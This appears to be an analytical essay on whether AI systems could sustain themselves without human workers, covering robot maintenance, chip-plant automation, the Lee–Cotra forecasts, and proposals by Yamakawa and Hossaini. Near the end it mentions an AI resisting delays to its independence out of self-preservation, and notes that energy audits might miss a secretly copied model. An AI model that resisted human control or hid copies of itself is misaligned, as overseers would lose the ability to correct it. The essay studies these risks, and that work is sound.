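At least two of the four robots would be working for all but about four hours a year. But the calculation assumes that the robots fail independently, and according to the paper, shared software, rails or power could disable several at once. A shared fault that stopped all four for 1 per cent of the time would add about 88 hours a year to those four hours. The design therefore also includes winches and rails that work without power. As a last resort, a visiting machine can replace all the robots, and people can intervene if that fails.

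### Hands, motors and numbers

To replace processors as well as repair them, the AIs would need robots in factories and mines. Lee and Cotra agree that today's humanoid robots cannot do this work, but disagree about why.

Lee blames the hardware, pointing out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard. Bai reports that robots in earlier data-centre trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple jobs, which supports Lee's view.

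Cotra notes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and suspects that the robots mainly lack intelligence. Having a skilled person control a robot remotely could test this. If that person could do the job through the robot's cameras and hands, the robot's body would be good enough and the problem would be its software.

Robots may not need dexterous hands to keep infrastructure running. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs.

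His point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. He imagines a robot that returns to the factory every week to have a worn-out elbow motor replaced. A million such robots would need 52 million new elbow motors a year. The robots might still meet the repair condition by fitting the motors themselves, but only if other machines could make motors at that rate.

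Lee expects the step from a convincing prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asks whether one should extrapolate if production of capable robots were doubling every year. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output annually. Their total would reach about 10 million after ten years, pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and pass a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra says an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and factories growing at this rate could make that many within her ten-year forecast. Reaching Lee's 100 million in that time would require faster growth. If output doubled every six months, it would take about seven years.

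Part of their disagreement is therefore about how many robots the AIs would need and when to start counting. Lee would start only once a robot had all the relevant abilities of a human body. He accepts that manufacturing costs would then fall fairly predictably, but doesn't think the same of improvements in reliability. His example is Waymo's self-driving cars. Their software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but the rest took much longer than people expected.

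### Chip plants and the last one per cent

Lee thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, production might stop for decades. Cotra describes two ways AI could acquire the knowledge to replace them. Companies might already have trained AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Or AI might be so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, run a plant badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

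Under her second answer, the AIs would have to restart production before too few processors remained to run the work. If half the existing processors would be lost in one to three years, the AIs might have time for a year of trial and error, but not decades. Her first answer avoids this problem, provided the companies have finished the training before the people disappear.

Lee and Cotra also discuss whether companies have enough reason to automate. Lee asks whether replacing workers would make a chip plant much faster, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine tasks and people are there largely to fix them. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can supply. Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, adds that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build plants in the United States. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable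 but suspects the hard part is transferring expertise.

Companies may have a strong incentive to automate most of a factory but little incentive to remove the last workers. A plant that automates 990 of its 1,000 jobs saves 99 per cent of its wages. The last ten jobs may be the hardest to automate, and automating them would save the least money. Lee expects that in most industries, cheap specialized machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person will do the rest. Such an economy could be extremely productive and still fail Cotra's criterion.

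Collier raised a similar problem with suppliers. Chips depend on thousands of components and materials, and automating each of those industries separately would bring less profit than automating chip plants. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from broad training data. If one kind of robot could do almost any job, nobody would have to design a special machine to replace the last ten workers. Her argument therefore depends on robots being cheap and adaptable as well as capable.

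She also describes a route without humanoids, in which highly intelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory work that led to tiny self-reproducing machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find some such technology eventually, but that it might take decades. Nobody has designed these machines, so there is no production trend to consult, and this part of the disagreement depends on how much one expects intelligence alone to achieve.

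### Two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch their cost and ease of repair. Cotra would count any automation, including specialized robots, that reduced human work in making chips and power. Lee regards humanoids as the important sign, because specialized machines usually leave something for a person to do. Meta's robot arms therefore support Cotra's forecast a little by her standard, but are hardly evidence against Lee's forecast. Hong and colleagues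 prefer many small robots to a few humanoids because they expect the small robots to be cheaper and easier to repair. If they are right, data centres could become highly automated without the humanoids Lee is watching for.

Evidence from 2026 fits Lee's description of the present but does little to test Cotra's prediction. The data-centre robots work under supervision on a few tasks, while her forecast depends on AI becoming much better at learning physical work over the next decade. Lee's examples, such as delivery robots that worked well six years ago and are still not everywhere, come from a period when robots had much less capable software. They are still good evidence that building, repairing and paying for machines takes time, even once the technology works.

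Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of producing and running AI, listing what people and machines do at each stage. Such a map would be more informative than either forecast. Updating it every year would show whether the number of essential people was falling and which jobs still needed at least as many people as before.

### Yamakawa's list of technologies

Before the debate, Yamakawa (2024) tried to list the abilities AI would need. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* identifies 21 "self-sustaining technologies" in five groups, based partly on answers from ChatGPT.

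| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, spare parts, manufacturing, self-replication |
| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Identifying objects, touch and other senses |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Reinforcement learning, applying old knowledge to new problems |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Communication between agents, ethical judgement |

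The list is useful because it shows that survival takes more than energy and repairs, but counting the items would be a poor measure of progress. The items differ greatly in difficulty. AI developers already use reinforcement learning, which is one item, while manufacturing, also one item, includes keeping semiconductor factories running. The items also overlap. A system that could manufacture new hardware equivalent to its own, as the self-replication item requires, would have solved most of the manufacturing problem.

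Yamakawa then had language models rate how hard each technology would be to achieve under four conditions: with full human help, with remote help, without help on Earth, and without help in space. The ratings ran from level 1 (a few months to several years) to level 5 (possibly over a century). He concluded that complete independence would probably take more than a hundred years at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably.

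These ratings are opinions, and the models disagreed. In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased, and hardest in space. In the fifth, the order was reversed, and most of the ratings for space were 2.5, which would mean a few decades. Google's Gemini produced both the fifth run and one of the other four, so its ratings are not a reliable basis for a forecast.

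Agreement among the other four runs is not strong support either, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. The wording of the question is also a problem, because in the English version of the ChatGPT prompt, the two conditions without people have identical descriptions and differ only in a label and a note about building facilities in space. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much.

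His discussion of the consequences does not depend on the ratings. People have bargaining power as long as AI needs them for physical work, so they might choose to delay its independence. He warns that an AI trying to preserve itself might resist the delay, which could cause the conflict people hoped to avoid.

### A ban on gathering energy

To prevent AI from sustaining itself without people, Hossaini (2025) proposes in *Modelling the Threat from AI* to restrict its ability to harvest energy directly from the environment. The abstract recommends engineering standards that prohibit this ability, but the article itself proposes only to regulate it. Hossaini argues that the more immediate danger comes from machines that behave like organisms, even if they are not very intelligent. Bacteria take in energy and use it to maintain and reproduce themselves, and a machine that could do the same might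 spread as harmfully as smallpox or zebra mussels.

Such a rule is appealing because inspectors could check compliance without knowing an AI's goals. It is easier to establish whether a machine has solar panels than whether it has good values, and Hossaini rightly says that safety standards should be measurable.

Gathering energy is a poor sign of self-sufficiency. A solar-powered lawnmower collects its own energy but makes none of its own parts. A data centre that draws power from the grid could be part of a self-sufficient system if robots ran the power stations. A ban on AI systems that gather their own energy would cover the lawnmower if it counted as an AI system, but might allow the data centre. Regulators would have to decide whether the rule applied to each machine or to the whole system, including its power stations.

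Hossaini equates seeking energy from the environment with autocatalysis, in which a system produces what it needs for its own further production, but these are different abilities. Many devices run on sunlight, but none uses it to build more solar panels and more of itself. A rule aimed at self-sufficiency would have to cover production, for instance by requiring human approval for any factory that could make chips or robots without human workers. Keeping one essential import under human control might also work, if the AIs could not make it or stockpile enough to last until they learned how.

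He also suggests energy audits to detect machines that have begun to act for themselves. An audit might reveal a large unexplained load, but probably not a single copied model. A server using 10 kilowatts in a 100-megawatt data centre would account for 0.01 per cent of the electricity, and if it was already supposed to be running, the audit might show nothing unusual.
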